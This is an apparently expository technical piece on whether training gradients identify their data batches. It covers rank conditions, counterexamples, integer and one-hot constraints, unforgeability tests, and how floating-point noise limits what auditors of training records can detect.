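Because WᵀP = 0, adding P to the inputs doesn't change the sum that any first-layer unit computes for any example, so all later outputs and predictions stay the same. With the labels unchanged, the error signals also stay the same, and so do all the bias gradients and the weight gradients of every later layer. The first layer's weight gradient is XD/b, where X holds the original inputs, one example per column. Adding P to X changes this gradient by PD/b, which is zero by the other condition.

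P contains db unknown numbers. WᵀP = 0 supplies d₁b equations and PD = 0 supplies d₁d. If

db > d₁(d + b),

the unknowns outnumber the equations, so infinitely many changes satisfy both conditions. This is the condition in Proposition 2. It is sufficient but not necessary. The two cats have 2 × 2 = 4 unknowns and 1 × (2 + 2) = 4 equations, so the proposition doesn't apply to them, yet a suitable change exists.

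The paper gives the number of independent solutions as db minus the rank of the combined equations. This can be made more explicit. Each column of P must be a change to one image that the first-layer weights miss, and such changes form a space of dimension d − rank(W). Each row of P must be a pattern of changes across the batch that cancels against the error signals, and such patterns form a space of dimension b − rank(D). Any image change can be paired with any pattern, and sums of these pairs give every solution. The dimension is therefore

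(d − rank(W)) × (b − rank(D)).

For the cats, this is (2 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 1. The one free number is the size of the change, which was 10 in the example above.

Suliman and colleagues constructed an example from 32 handwritten digits and a network with 8 hidden units. With d = 784, b = 32 and d₁ = 8, there are 25,088 unknowns and 6,528 equations. If W and D both have rank 8, the largest possible, the solutions have 776 × 24 = 18,624 free dimensions. Subtracting the number of equations from the number of unknowns gives 18,560, which is 64 too few because both conditions imply WᵀPD = 0, making 8 × 8 of the equations redundant. The updates from the original and altered batches differed by about 10⁻⁷, presumably because of rounding, since they would be identical in exact arithmetic.

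As with the convolutional networks, adding more layers wouldn't remove any of these solutions. If the 8 units fed another hidden layer of 10,000 units, the network would have almost 200,000 parameters and pass the order condition easily, but all 18,624 dimensions would remain free.

Infinitely many solutions can still make up a vanishingly small share of all batches, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that the volume of data whose gradients come within ε of a target shrinks like a power of ε, and extend the result to batches. They conclude that a randomly drawn batch is very unlikely to match the target. This is compatible with Proposition 2. The 18,624-dimensional family has zero volume in a space of 25,088 dimensions, but someone who already has the true batch can find members of the family by solving linear equations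 rather than drawing batches at random.

### How wide does the first layer have to be?

The product (d − rank(W)) × (b − rank(D)) is zero if either factor is zero. A first layer with at least d units usually responds to every change in an image, so rank(W) = d. If the layer has at least b units, the examples' error signals are usually linearly independent, so rank(D) = b and changes to the images cannot cancel one another. The family in Proposition 2 therefore generally disappears once the first layer has at least as many units as the smaller of d and b.

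For 32 digits, 32 units are normally enough. The inequality in Proposition 2 holds only up to 30 units, but at 31 units the product is 753 × 1, which leaves 753 dimensions free.

Some wide layers are exceptions. In a network with one hidden layer, the first-layer error signals come from the output errors, which have rank at most 9 when there are ten classes. ReLU usually raises the rank because different images switch on different units. But if 20 of the 32 images switch on the same units, their error signals have rank at most 9, however wide the layer is. At least 11 independent patterns of changes to those images then cancel in the gradient. With 100 units, this leaves at least 684 × 11 = 7,524 free dimensions.

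Even when the family contains only the true batch, other batches may give the same gradient. Proposition 2 covers only changes that leave every unit's sum and every label the same, but other batches may change the sums and the error signals in ways that cancel out in the gradient. For example, changing an input in the two-parameter model always changes the output, so the family contains only the true batch, but the infinitely many three-input batches on the circle all give the same gradient.

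Results that establish uniqueness need further information. *SPEAR* (2024), a paper on exact reconstruction, starts from the first layer's weight gradient, which is a product of error signals and inputs. For a batch of b images, if both factors have full rank, this gradient alone determines them only up to a b-by-b mixing matrix. Replacing the images with b linearly independent mixtures of them and adjusting the error signals to compensate would give the same product.

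ReLU helps to rule out the false mixtures. An image's error signal is zero at every unit that is off for that image, which is about half the units at the start of training. A mixture of two images' signals is typically zero only at units that are off for both images, or about a quarter of them. The true signals can therefore be identified by their extra zeros, and the bias gradient determines their scale. When the layer has more units than the batch has examples, this determines the images up to their order with high probability.

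Wang and colleagues instead combine gradients across the hidden units of a wide network with random weights and squared loss. In this setting, each hidden unit's output-weight gradient is the same function evaluated at that unit's incoming weights. An investigator can use these values to estimate a weighted sum of each input's three-way product with itself. If the inputs are linearly independent, this sum can be split into its parts in only one way, whereas a sum of two-way products would leave a mixing problem like the one above. The method requires a width roughly proportional to d, with additional factors that depend on the batch size.

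Averaging therefore doesn't necessarily destroy the information in a batch. But both arguments are most convincing for networks near the start of training, and an auditor can't assume they apply to a checkpoint from late in a run.

### Logistic regression with unrestricted labels

Networks with no hidden layers are even less able to separate examples. Suliman and colleagues consider logistic regression without biases, where the entire gradient is XD/b. Each row of D adds up to zero, so the rank of D, and therefore of the gradient, is at most n − 1 for n classes. By their Proposition 3, if the batch size b is greater than the gradient's rank, infinitely many batches of the same size produce that gradient. With ten classes, this applies to every batch of ten or more examples.

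The proof lets the inputs and labels be arbitrary real numbers. It replaces D with another error table D′, whose rows each sum to zero, and looks for inputs X′ such that X′D′ = XD. The paper requires only that D′ have the same rank as the gradient, which isn't quite enough, because the gradient's rows must be linear combinations of the rows of D′. For example, if all the gradient's rows are multiples of (1, −1, 0) and all the rows of D′ are multiples of (0, 1, −1), both have rank 1 but no X′ works. Suitable tables always exist, so the proposition still holds, and because b exceeds the rank, each such table allows infinitely many X′.

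If labels can be any vectors, we can then choose them to produce the errors that D′ requires. Suppose the model predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for one of the new images and D′ requires an error of (−0.4, 0.6, −0.2). The label (0.9, −0.3, 0.4) gives exactly that error. Its entries sum to 1, but it doesn't name a class, and no ordinary image dataset contains a label like it. Requiring one-hot labels was a harmless normalisation for a single example, but here it would exclude nearly all the batches that Proposition 3 provides.

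Even with the original labels fixed, many different batches give the same gradient if pixels can take any real value. The argument behind Proposition 2 also works without hidden layers, where W is the matrix of output weights. For 32 digits in ten classes, the pixels can vary in at least (784 − 10) × (32 − 9) = 17,802 dimensions without changing the gradient. Adding biases wouldn't reduce this freedom, because these pixel changes leave the error signals, and hence the bias gradients, unchanged.

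Suliman and colleagues built their examples from handwritten digits and small colour photographs by changing the error table. The updates from the altered batches again matched the originals to about 10⁻⁷. Like Proposition 2, these examples show that equivalent real-valued batches exist, but not that any of them could pass for real data.

### What the gradient still determines

Some features of a batch are identified even when the whole batch isn't, as with the income effects in Koopmans's demand curve. In the two-parameter model, the batches (0, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 6) give the same gradient, but that gradient still identifies the average of the inputs, the average of their squares, and therefore their variance.

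In a fully connected network, the gradient always determines the error-weighted sums of the inputs and the sums of the error signals. Sometimes these sums are enough to approximately recover an individual image. Eloul and colleagues consider an untrained classifier with n classes and no hidden layers, which initially gives each class a probability of about 1/n. The output unit for a class has an error signal near −1 for an image of that class and near 1/n for every other image. If only one image in the batch belongs to the class, dividing the unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives mostly that image.

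This works better when there are more classes. In a batch of eight faces, each of a different person, from a dataset of 5,749 people, the division gives the right face a weight of about 1.001 and each of the others about −0.0002. In a batch of eight different digits, the weights are 4.5 and −0.5, so the result is badly mixed. But if two images share a label, the division gives roughly their average, even with thousands of classes.

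An auditor can identify the number of examples in each class even when the gradient reveals nothing about the images themselves. In the version of the cat-and-dog network whose hidden unit is always off, the predicted probability of "cat" is about 0.27 for every picture. The bias gradient for the cat score is then 0.27 minus the fraction of cats in the batch. A value of −0.03 means that 30 per cent of the pictures were cats, but the gradient would be the same for any other cat pictures. In most networks the predictions depend on the images, so the auditor can't calculate the proportions this way.

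The rank of the first layer's weight gradient also puts a lower limit on the batch size. It can't exceed the number of examples, so a gradient of rank 32 must have come from at least 32 examples. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) notes that the rank equals the batch size under suitable full-rank conditions.

Dividing a first-layer unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives a weighted combination of the images in the batch, with weights that total 1 but may be negative. With two images, this combination lies on the straight line through them, and with three it lies on a plane through them. In general, the combinations from a batch of b images lie in the batch's affine hull, a flat space with at most b − 1 dimensions. If the gradient provides b sufficiently independent combinations, it identifies the whole hull, which contains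 every image in the batch.

The gradient can be enough to prove that a photograph was not in the batch. Suppose the auditor knows that the batch held 32 images and the gradient determines a 31-dimensional hull. Every batch of 32 images with that gradient must have the same hull, so a photograph outside the hull can't have been in the batch. In a space of 784 dimensions, almost every photograph is outside. Being inside doesn't prove that a photograph was used, since the average of two images in the batch is also inside.

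The test works only if the first layer has at least as many units as the batch has examples. The network with 8 hidden units gives at most 8 independent combinations of the 32 digits, which is too few to determine the hull.

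## Do limits on pixel values and labels make the batch unique?

A company that wants to pass off a false batch can't use just any batch with the right gradient. In the audit that Suliman and colleagues describe, the auditor rejects a batch without replaying it if any pixel value falls outside the permitted set or any label isn't one-hot. Many of the batches from Propositions 2 and 3 would fail this check because they contain fractional or negative pixel values, or labels such as (0.9, −0.3, 0.4).

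Limits on pixel values and labels rule out most false batches, but some false batches can still satisfy every limit. Small examples that readers can check by hand show how much each limit contributes.

### Keeping pixels between 0 and 255

Suppose pixels can still take fractional values but must stay between 0 and 255. If every pixel in the true batch lies strictly inside that range, the limit does not help make the batch unique. We can shrink any change that satisfies the two equations behind Proposition 2 until it keeps every pixel in range, and it will still satisfy both equations.

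In the network with one hidden unit, the two cat pictures (50, 200) and (100, 150) can become (50 + t, 200 − t) and (100 − t, 150 + t) without changing the gradient. Keeping the pixels in range limits t to between −50 and 100, which still leaves infinitely many possible batches.

The limit matters more when pixels are pure black or pure white, because such a pixel can change in only one direction. If both cat pictures were (0, 250), brightening the first pixel of one would require darkening the first pixel of the other below 0, so this change would be impossible.

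Handwritten digits have mostly black backgrounds, so the limit on pixel values can rule out some substitute batches. Suppose the model is a logistic regression, one corner pixel is black in every image, and the batch contains no 7s. The error signal for class 7 is then the predicted probability of a 7, which is positive for every image. The gradient for the weight between the corner pixel and class 7 is the average of the corner's value times this error signal. Since pixel values can't be negative, the average is zero only if the corner is black in every image, so any substitute batch without 7s must also have black corners. In a batch with 7s, the error signals for the 7s are negative, so brighter corners on them can offset brighter corners on other digits.

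### Requiring whole pixel values

Requiring pixel values to be whole numbers is a much stronger restriction. A pixel must change by at least 1 or not at all, so changes can no longer be made arbitrarily small. The number of candidates also becomes finite, although 784 pixels with 256 values each still allow 256^784 images, a number with 1,889 digits.

In the model with two parameters, the three-input batches with the same gradient as (0, 4, 5) form a circle. Inputs on this circle never fall below about −0.055, so the range limit removes very little of it. But the circle contains only two batches of whole numbers, (0, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 6).

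For the two cats, t can be any of the 151 whole numbers from −50 to 100. These give 76 different batches, because t and 50 − t produce the same two pictures in the opposite order. All 76 have valid pixels and labels, and the auditor can't tell them apart.

The cats have so many substitutes because the hidden unit's two weights are equal, so adding 1 to one pixel offsets subtracting 1 from the other. If the weights were 0.01 and 0.0137, the smallest whole-number change that kept the unit's sum the same would add 137 to the first pixel and subtract 100 from the second. Changes of that size in opposite directions would push at least one of the two cats' pixel values outside the allowed range. Trained weights rarely have simple ratios, so requiring whole pixel values is a serious obstacle to using the method behind Proposition 2.

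### Requiring one-hot labels

The method behind Proposition 3 depends on choosing the error signals first and the labels last. One-hot labels make this impossible, because each error signal must then equal the model's prediction minus a one-hot label, and the prediction depends on an image the forger hasn't found yet. The forger must therefore solve a nonlinear problem instead of a set of linear equations.

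Requiring one-hot labels reduces the infinitely many possible labels for a given set of 32 digit images to 10³² combinations. It doesn't restrict the images themselves. Under logistic regression, their pixels can still vary without changing the gradient, as long as fractional values are allowed. One-hot labels therefore can't make the batch unique without limits on pixel values.

### Four images with interchangeable labels

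All the restrictions together still don't guarantee a unique batch. A counterexample uses logistic regression with biases, two classes called A and B, and images of two pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. (Suliman and colleagues also divide pixel values by 255, so that white becomes 1.) The following two batches contain the same four images with opposite labels.

| Image | Label in the first batch | Label in the second batch |
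|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | B |
| (1, 1) | A | B |
| (0, 1) | B | A |
| (1, 0) | B | A |

Let p(m) be the probability of class A that the model predicts for image m. The gradient for the weight between pixel k and class A is

¼ [ Σ p(m) xₖ(m) − (total of pixel k over the images labelled A) ].

The predictions depend on the images and the parameters but not on the labels, so the first term is the same for both batches. The images labelled A are (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the first batch, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the second. In both batches, each pixel position sums to 1 across these two images. The gradient for class A's bias depends on the labels only through the number of images labelled A, which is two in each batch. The entries for class B are the negatives of those for class A, so all six entries of the gradient are the same in both batches.

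This argument doesn't depend on the parameter values, so the two batches give the same gradient at every checkpoint, even though they have no labelled example in common. An auditor who sees the update can't tell whether the company trained on the white image as an A or as a B.

The pattern is the "exclusive or" problem, a standard example of something a classifier without hidden layers can't learn. The same pattern can occur in larger images. Suppose a company scans two pages, each once plain and once with the same stamp in a blank margin. The plain first page and the stamped second page add up, pixel by pixel, to the same total as the stamped first page and the plain second page. If one pair has label A and the other has label B, the company can swap the labels without changing the gradient.

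### When do the images determine the labels?

A general rule explains the example. Write the images as the columns of a table, add a row of ones underneath for the biases, and call the result X₁. If Y and Y′ are two sets of labels for the same images, with one label in each column, they give the same gradient in logistic regression exactly when

X₁(Y − Y′)ᵀ = 0.

If X₁ has full column rank, this equation holds only when Y = Y′. The gradient then identifies the labels of the given images.

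Economists will recognise this as the rule against perfect collinearity in regression. If a dataset records wages, other income and total income, a regression can't determine a separate coefficient for each, because total income is the sum of the other two. Here the images are the variables and their labels are the coefficients. The four-image example fails the test because (0, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1) + (1, 0), and the ones also have the same sum on both sides.

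Full column rank is possible only if the batch has at most one more image than each image has pixels, which limits it to 785 images for handwritten digits. But a batch that fails this test may still have unique labels. For example, the one-pixel images 0, 1 and 3 fail because the coefficients 2, −3 and 1 give a weighted pixel sum of zero (2·0 − 3·1 + 1·3 = 0) and also add up to zero (2 − 3 + 1 = 0). These coefficients don't give a second labelling, because replacing one one-hot label with another changes each entry by −1, 0 or 1, not by 2 or 3.

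With two classes, a second labelling gives the same gradient if and only if some group of images labelled A has the same pixel totals as a group of equal size labelled B. With enough images, such matches are unavoidable. For b digit images in ten classes, there are 10ᵇ possible labellings. The labels affect the gradient only through the number of images in each class and their pixel totals, and the figures for nine classes determine those for the tenth. Each pixel total is a whole number between 0 and 255b. Above about 50,200 images, there are more labellings than possible sets of totals, so at least two labellings must give the same gradient, though the true labelling may not be one of them. MNIST, the usual dataset of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images.

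Hidden layers can break these ties. In a ReLU network, the two batches in the four-image example still give the same gradient if all four images activate the same units, because the network then applies a single linear formula to them. But suppose one hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, so it is active only for (1, 1), where it outputs 0.5. The gradient for the weight between this unit and class A is then 0.125(p − 1) if (1, 1) has label A and 0.125p if it has label B, so the auditor can tell the batches apart. More generally, the rank test applies to the outputs of the last hidden layer instead of the pixels, so a wide last layer usually determines the labels once the images are known.

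### Searching every possible batch

Suliman and colleagues searched by brute force for valid matches, using four-pixel images, three classes and only a few permitted values per pixel. They tested logistic regression and a network with ten hidden ReLU units. In each setting, they drew one true batch at random and compared its gradient with the gradient of every other batch of the same size. None of the searches found a match.

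| Permitted values per pixel | Batch sizes searched | Batches in the largest search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 1,712,304 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 2,362,041 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 294,528 |
| 5 | 1 and 2 | 1,756,875 |
| 6 | 1 and 2 | 7,556,328 |

These results do not contradict the four-image example, because each search tested only one batch and most batches have no label-swapped twin. In logistic regression with biases, swapping labels requires at least four different images, so only two of the fourteen settings could contain a twin. Both use only black and white pixels and have batches of four or five images.

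Of the 194,580 possible batches of four, 600 are twins, or about 0.3 per cent. There are 100 ways to choose two different pairs of images with the same pixel totals, and six ways to give one class to the first pair and another to the second. Adding a fifth example to each of these batches gives at least 24,000 twins among the 1,712,304 batches of five, or 1.4 per cent. A random draw would probably miss them at either size. The searches are good evidence that matches are uncommon in very small problems, but they couldn't have shown that there are none.

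Searching every possible batch is not feasible for real images. Even for two-pixel images with 256 possible values per pixel and three classes, there are about 19 billion possible batches of two, which Suliman and colleagues considered too many to search.

They conjecture that finding a valid match may be computationally infeasible, even for logistic regression. This can't be true of every batch, since anyone can find the twin in the four-image example, but it may well be true of ordinary batches. To replace the images while keeping the labels and every unit's sum, a forger must solve linear equations in whole numbers within a fixed range. This is a form of integer programming, for which no known method is fast in every case. But a problem that is hard in its worst cases can be easy in typical ones, so the conjecture needs more support. Its main support so far is that nobody has published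 an efficient method.

*A Study of Privacy Preservation in Machine Learning Systems* (Suliman, 2026) describes it as unresolved whether any of the changes behind Proposition 2 keep the images valid, even in simple linear models. Volume bounds like those of Dixit and colleagues can't show whether valid matches exist, because any finite collection of images has zero volume, but counting can settle part of the question.

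### More batches than gradients

If there are more valid batches than possible gradients, some batches must share a gradient. A computer normally stores each gradient entry in 32 bits (binary digits), so LeNet's whole gradient takes 61,706 × 32 = 1,974,592 bits. An MNIST image has 784 pixels of 8 bits each, or 6,272 bits, so the gradient takes about as many bits as 315 images. Some valid batches of more than roughly 315 images must therefore have exactly the same stored gradient. Including the labels and ignoring the order of the images changes this threshold by about one image.

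The imbalance grows quickly with batch size. For batches of 1,000 images, there are on average more than 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ valid batches for each possible stored gradient, so no training method that stores its gradients this way could make every valid batch of that size identifiable.

But almost all of these batches consist of images that look like television static. The valid domain allows them because it restricts only pixel values and labels, but an auditor who looked at the stated data would notice that the images weren't handwritten digits. Suppose, for illustration, that only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2⁶²⁷² possible images looked like digits. The counting argument would then guarantee that two batches share a gradient only if the batches had more than about 2,000 images. It also doesn't provide a way to find a matching batch.

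A similar count shows that valid changes of the kind Suliman asks about exist, at least for artificial batches. In logistic regression with ten classes, 784 pixels and any fixed weights in the usual 32-bit format, every weight is a multiple of 2⁻¹⁴⁹ and smaller than 2¹²⁸ in absolute value. The ten class scores can therefore take at most about 2²⁹⁵⁰ combinations of values. There are 128⁷⁸⁴ = 2⁵⁴⁸⁸ images whose pixels are all whole numbers from 0 to 127, so two different images, u and v, must have exactly the same ten scores.

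Suppose a batch consists of two identical grey images, with every pixel at 127 and the same label. Adding u − v to one image and subtracting it from the other leaves the batch's gradient exactly the same. Every pixel stays between 0 and 254, neither image's scores change, and the two changes cancel when the gradients are averaged. They cancel because the grey images have identical error signals, which two images in an ordinary batch almost never have.

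*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes another way to obtain matching gradients, with substitute data that would be realistic. It considers two datasets drawn independently from the same source. As the batch size grows, averages over each dataset converge to the same value, so the probability that one dataset can replace the other within any chosen tolerance approaches 1. The paper adds that arbitrarily similar parameters are identical in practice because computers store finitely many digits.

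However, the batches might have to be enormous. The paper's lower bound on the probability is useful only if the batch size exceeds σ²/ε², where σ² measures how much gradients vary between examples and ε is the tolerance. If σ² is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁷, that means more than 10¹⁴ examples. Smaller batches may also match, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

### Ruling out matches within a fixed pool

An auditor can narrow the candidates much further by considering only examples from a fixed pool, such as the company's declared dataset. A pool of 25,600 images contains about 2⁶⁴¹ batches of 64, far fewer than the 2¹⁹⁷⁴⁵⁹² possible stored gradients for LeNet, so counting alone no longer guarantees that two batches produce the same gradient.

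It doesn't prove that they all differ, either. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions that guarantee they all differ for a particular checkpoint and pool. An auditor can check these conditions by computer. The full account is in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2023).

The auditor first computes the gradient of every example in the pool at the checkpoint and puts these gradients side by side as the columns of a table G. Suppose two batches of the same size have the same gradient. Give each example the number 1 if it is only in the first batch, −1 if it is only in the second, and 0 if it is in both or neither. If z is the list of these numbers, then

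Gz = 0.

If the columns of G are linearly independent, the only such z is all zeros, so no two different batches from the pool can match. This is the collinearity rule applied to the examples' gradients instead of the images. The condition is stricter than necessary, since it also rules out combinations with weights such as 2 or 0.7. But according to Baluta, testing directly for a suitable whole-number z seems as hard as integer programming.

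Baluta's practical test looks only at whether numbers are odd or even. Suppose a pool has three examples with these gradients:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Parameter 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Parameter 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

No two different batches from this pool can have the same gradient. A match would require some of these columns, with plus or minus signs, to add up to zero. Example 3 can't be one of them, because it has the only odd number in the last row and would make that row's total odd. Without Example 3, Example 2 has the only odd number in the middle row, so it is ruled out for the same reason. That leaves only Example 1, whose gradient isn't zero.

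For real gradients, the test uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary digits after the point. The software replaces every entry with its last binary digit and checks whether the columns are independent in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. If they are, no exact match exists in the pool; otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

Baluta ran the test on 55 checkpoints: 25 from LeNet, 25 from a network with 1,487,370 parameters and 5 from one with 5,742,986. Each pool came from 400 batches of 64 examples, and the gradients had 26 binary digits after the point. The test ruled out a match at every checkpoint, taking an average of about 23 seconds for LeNet and 2 hours 40 minutes for the largest network. When Baluta doubled the pool to 51,200 examples for the two smaller networks, the test again ruled out a match at every checkpoint tested.

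At five LeNet checkpoints, the test was never conclusive with fewer than 14 digits of precision after the point, and it was conclusive at all five with 21. This is presumably because examples that the model already classifies well have tiny gradients, which become all zeros at coarse precision. The proof covers exact matches in fixed-point arithmetic, but most training uses floating-point numbers, where the order of addition can slightly change a total.

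The test also needs at least as many parameters as examples. The four-image case has eight possible labelled examples but only six parameters, so the test correctly fails to certify that pool. Baluta gives the much larger case of T5-base, a language model with about 220 million parameters and a training collection of roughly 365 million records. An auditor could still test a smaller pool drawn from such a collection, but the result would apply only to that pool.

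If a photographer alleges that the company used a photograph, the auditor can add it to the pool and repeat the test. A conclusive result, together with an exact match at replay, would show that the company didn't use a batch containing only the photograph and declared examples. It wouldn't rule out a batch that combined the photograph with other images missing from the pool, and a company that had trained on one undeclared photograph might well have trained on more.

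## How much can an auditor tell apart when computation is noisy?

The previous sections mostly ignored the small differences between honest computations of the same training step. Because of these differences, an auditor who demands a perfect match will often reject a true statement. Accepting small differences avoids this, but the auditor will then also accept other batches whose gradients are close to the true one.

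### Why two honest replays differ

Most training uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so its rounding errors are far smaller, but every gradient involves a great many additions.

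Developers train models mostly on graphics cards (GPUs), which split a long sum among thousands of parallel units and then combine the partial totals. The order of addition depends on the card and on the routine the software picks. Suliman and colleagues trace the variation between replays to auto-tuning, in which the software times several routines for the same operation and uses the fastest. The timings depend partly on what else the machine is doing, so two runs on the same card can add the same numbers in different orders.

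*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further differences between types of chip. Some compute a × b + c with a single rounding at the end, while others also round the product. On the three-digit computer, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0.0001 with one rounding, but 0 if the computer first rounds 1.0201 to 1.02. Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, but NVIDIA's do not by default. Random number generators also differ, so the same seed produces different random choices on different chips.

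### What a tolerance does to the identified set

If the auditor accepts replays within a distance ε of the recorded checkpoint, the identified set becomes

{ B : B is admissible and ‖θᵢ₊₁ − (θᵢ − η ∇L(B; θᵢ))‖ ≤ ε },

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all parameters. The auditor has no basis for preferring one batch in this set to another, even if their gradients differ.

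In the one-parameter example from the first section, only one batch moves w to exactly 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.06, the auditor must also accept the batches that lead to 0.20 and 0.30, which brings the total to four. A tolerance of 0.02 would still leave only one batch, because the possible values of w are 0.05 apart. The number of batches the auditor can't tell apart therefore depends on how large the noise is compared with the gaps between the gradients of different batches.

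Economists have a similar problem, which they call weak identification. A quantity is weakly identified when different values of it lead to different observations, but the differences are too small for the available data to separate the values well. For example, rainfall that barely affects the harvest still identifies the demand curve in principle, but thirty years of prices and quantities might fit a wide range of slopes.

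The economist can hope for more years of data, but the company computed the recorded checkpoint only once, and the rounding errors from that computation remain in it. If the auditor replays the step a thousand times and averages the results, this removes only the auditor's own rounding errors.

In the two-parameter model, the batch with inputs 3 and 3 is weakly identified in this sense. Changing the inputs to 3 − t and 3 + t changes the gradient by only t², so an auditor who can measure the gradient only to within one millionth can't rule out any t up to one thousandth. The auditor can recover the inputs 2 and 4 more precisely, because the gradient changes in proportion to the change in the inputs. An error of one millionth in the gradient then allows an error of at most about five millionths in the inputs.

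### How large are honest errors?

To choose a sensible tolerance, an auditor needs to know how much honest replays differ. Suliman and colleagues measured this for four models: a small fully connected network for tabular data, LeNet for handwritten digits, a larger convolutional network for small colour photographs, and a transformer (the design behind today's language models) for film reviews. The models had between 1,601 and 5,742,986 parameters, and all were trained with a learning rate of 0.01.

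They replayed each training record ten times and reported the reproduction error, which is the largest distance between a replay and a recorded checkpoint. Every replay started from a recorded checkpoint, so errors did not build up from step to step. To compare hardware, they used an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100 graphics card.

| Arithmetic and hardware | Largest reproduction error |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, LeNet, batches of 100, same card | about 10⁻⁸ |
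| 32-bit, LeNet, batches of 100, other card | about 10⁻⁷ |
| 32-bit, any of the four models | no more than 10⁻⁶ |
| float16, four models | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| bfloat16, three models | 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 32-bit, LeNet, deterministic settings, same card | 0 |
| 32-bit, LeNet, deterministic settings, other card | about 10⁻⁶ |

Float16 and bfloat16 are 16-bit formats that developers use to speed up training. Float16 stores 10 binary digits of precision and bfloat16 stores 7, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format, so both round much more coarsely. Batch size changed the error by at most a factor of ten, and larger models did not consistently have larger errors.

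An error of 10⁻⁸ is close to the smallest that a 32-bit checkpoint can show. Near 0.05, a plausible size for a weight, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 4 × 10⁻⁹ apart. If seven of LeNet's 61,706 parameters were each off by one such step, the distance would be about 10⁻⁸.

Deterministic settings turn off auto-tuning and make the software use the same routines every time. When Suliman and colleagues replayed a record on the same card, these settings removed the error, but between the two cards they raised it from about 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁶. The fixed routine on one card may add numbers in a different order from the fixed routine on another.

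### How close do substitute batches come?

The corresponding figure for a false batch is its approximation error, the distance between the recorded update and the update computed from the substituted data. Existing substitution methods search for data, usually elsewhere in the same dataset, whose average gradient is close to the true batch's.

When Suliman and colleagues replaced every example in a batch, the approximation errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the largest reproduction errors in 32-bit and float16 arithmetic, and about 100 times as large in bfloat16. An auditor who had measured the reproduction errors would have caught all these substitutions. An earlier workshop paper, *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think*, also found approximation errors far larger than reproduction errors on several kinds of hardware.

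Replacing only one example is much easier. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, some approximation errors were as small as the reproduction error, and others were about ten times larger. In other settings, the approximation errors were ten to nearly 100,000 times the reproduction error.

The auditor's tolerance for numerical error determines how much a replacement example's gradient can differ from the original's without being detected. Replacing one example changes the update by η/b times the difference between the two gradients. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch of 100, η/b is 0.0001. LeNet's largest bfloat16 error was 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, so an auditor who allowed errors of that size would accept any replacement whose gradient is within 0.66 of the original's. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the gradients would have to be within 0.0001 of each other.

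Suliman and colleagues found that the approximation error also increases with the model's loss on the replaced example. Once a model has learned to classify a picture confidently, the picture's gradient is tiny, and any other picture with a tiny gradient can take its place. Early in training, most gradients are large and good replacements are scarce. Similarity among the pictures in a dataset did not predict the error.

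This makes it hard to hide an example throughout a training run. Developers usually train on their data in many complete passes, called epochs. If a photograph appears once in each of 50 epochs, a company that wants to deny using it must find 50 replacements, including some for the early steps. If even one step has an error clearly above the noise, the auditor can tell that the record is false.

The auditor still has to choose the tolerance. Suppose the auditor sees errors of about 10⁻⁸ on an RTX 4090 and sets the tolerance there. An honest company that trained on a V100 could then fail the audit, because its record could be off by 10⁻⁶. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ would prevent this but would also make it easier for a dishonest company to pass. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* reports substitutions on LeNet with errors of about that size for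 batches of 1,000.

A single distance is also a crude measure. Suppose honest noise shifts each of a million parameters by 10⁻⁹, giving a total distance of 10⁻⁶. Changing just one parameter by 10⁻⁶ gives the same distance, although that is 1,000 times the normal noise for a parameter. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the spread of differences between two gradients, percentile by percentile, with the spread in honest replays on ten types of GPU. Its limits rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest computations when the training settings were fixed. Reusing limits under different conditions raised the rate to 1.1 per cent at worst.

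Their method caught every violation they tested, including skipped data and altered inputs. But it is designed to catch only deviations visible in the gradient, so a false batch whose gradient differences look like ordinary noise would pass.

### Large batches from the same source

Better search methods might find closer substitutes, so past attempts don't establish how close a substitute can get. The theorem about large batches in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, mentioned in the previous section, does not depend on a particular search method.

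The proof starts with a single training step. Let μ be the average result of the step over all the examples that the source could supply. Let σ² be the expected squared distance between the result from one random example and μ. Averaging b independent examples divides this expected squared distance by b. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, the probability that a batch's result is at least ε away from μ is no more than

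q = σ²/(bε²).

If the true batch and a substitute both give results within ε of μ, their results are within 2ε of each other. A second dataset with n batches offers n chances to find such a substitute. The probability of success at this step is therefore at least

(1 − q)(1 − qⁿ).

For a run of m steps, the paper raises this expression to the power m, then raises the result to the power of the number of possible runs, so that the guarantee covers every run on the first dataset. As b grows, q approaches 0 and the probability approaches 1, however small the tolerance is.

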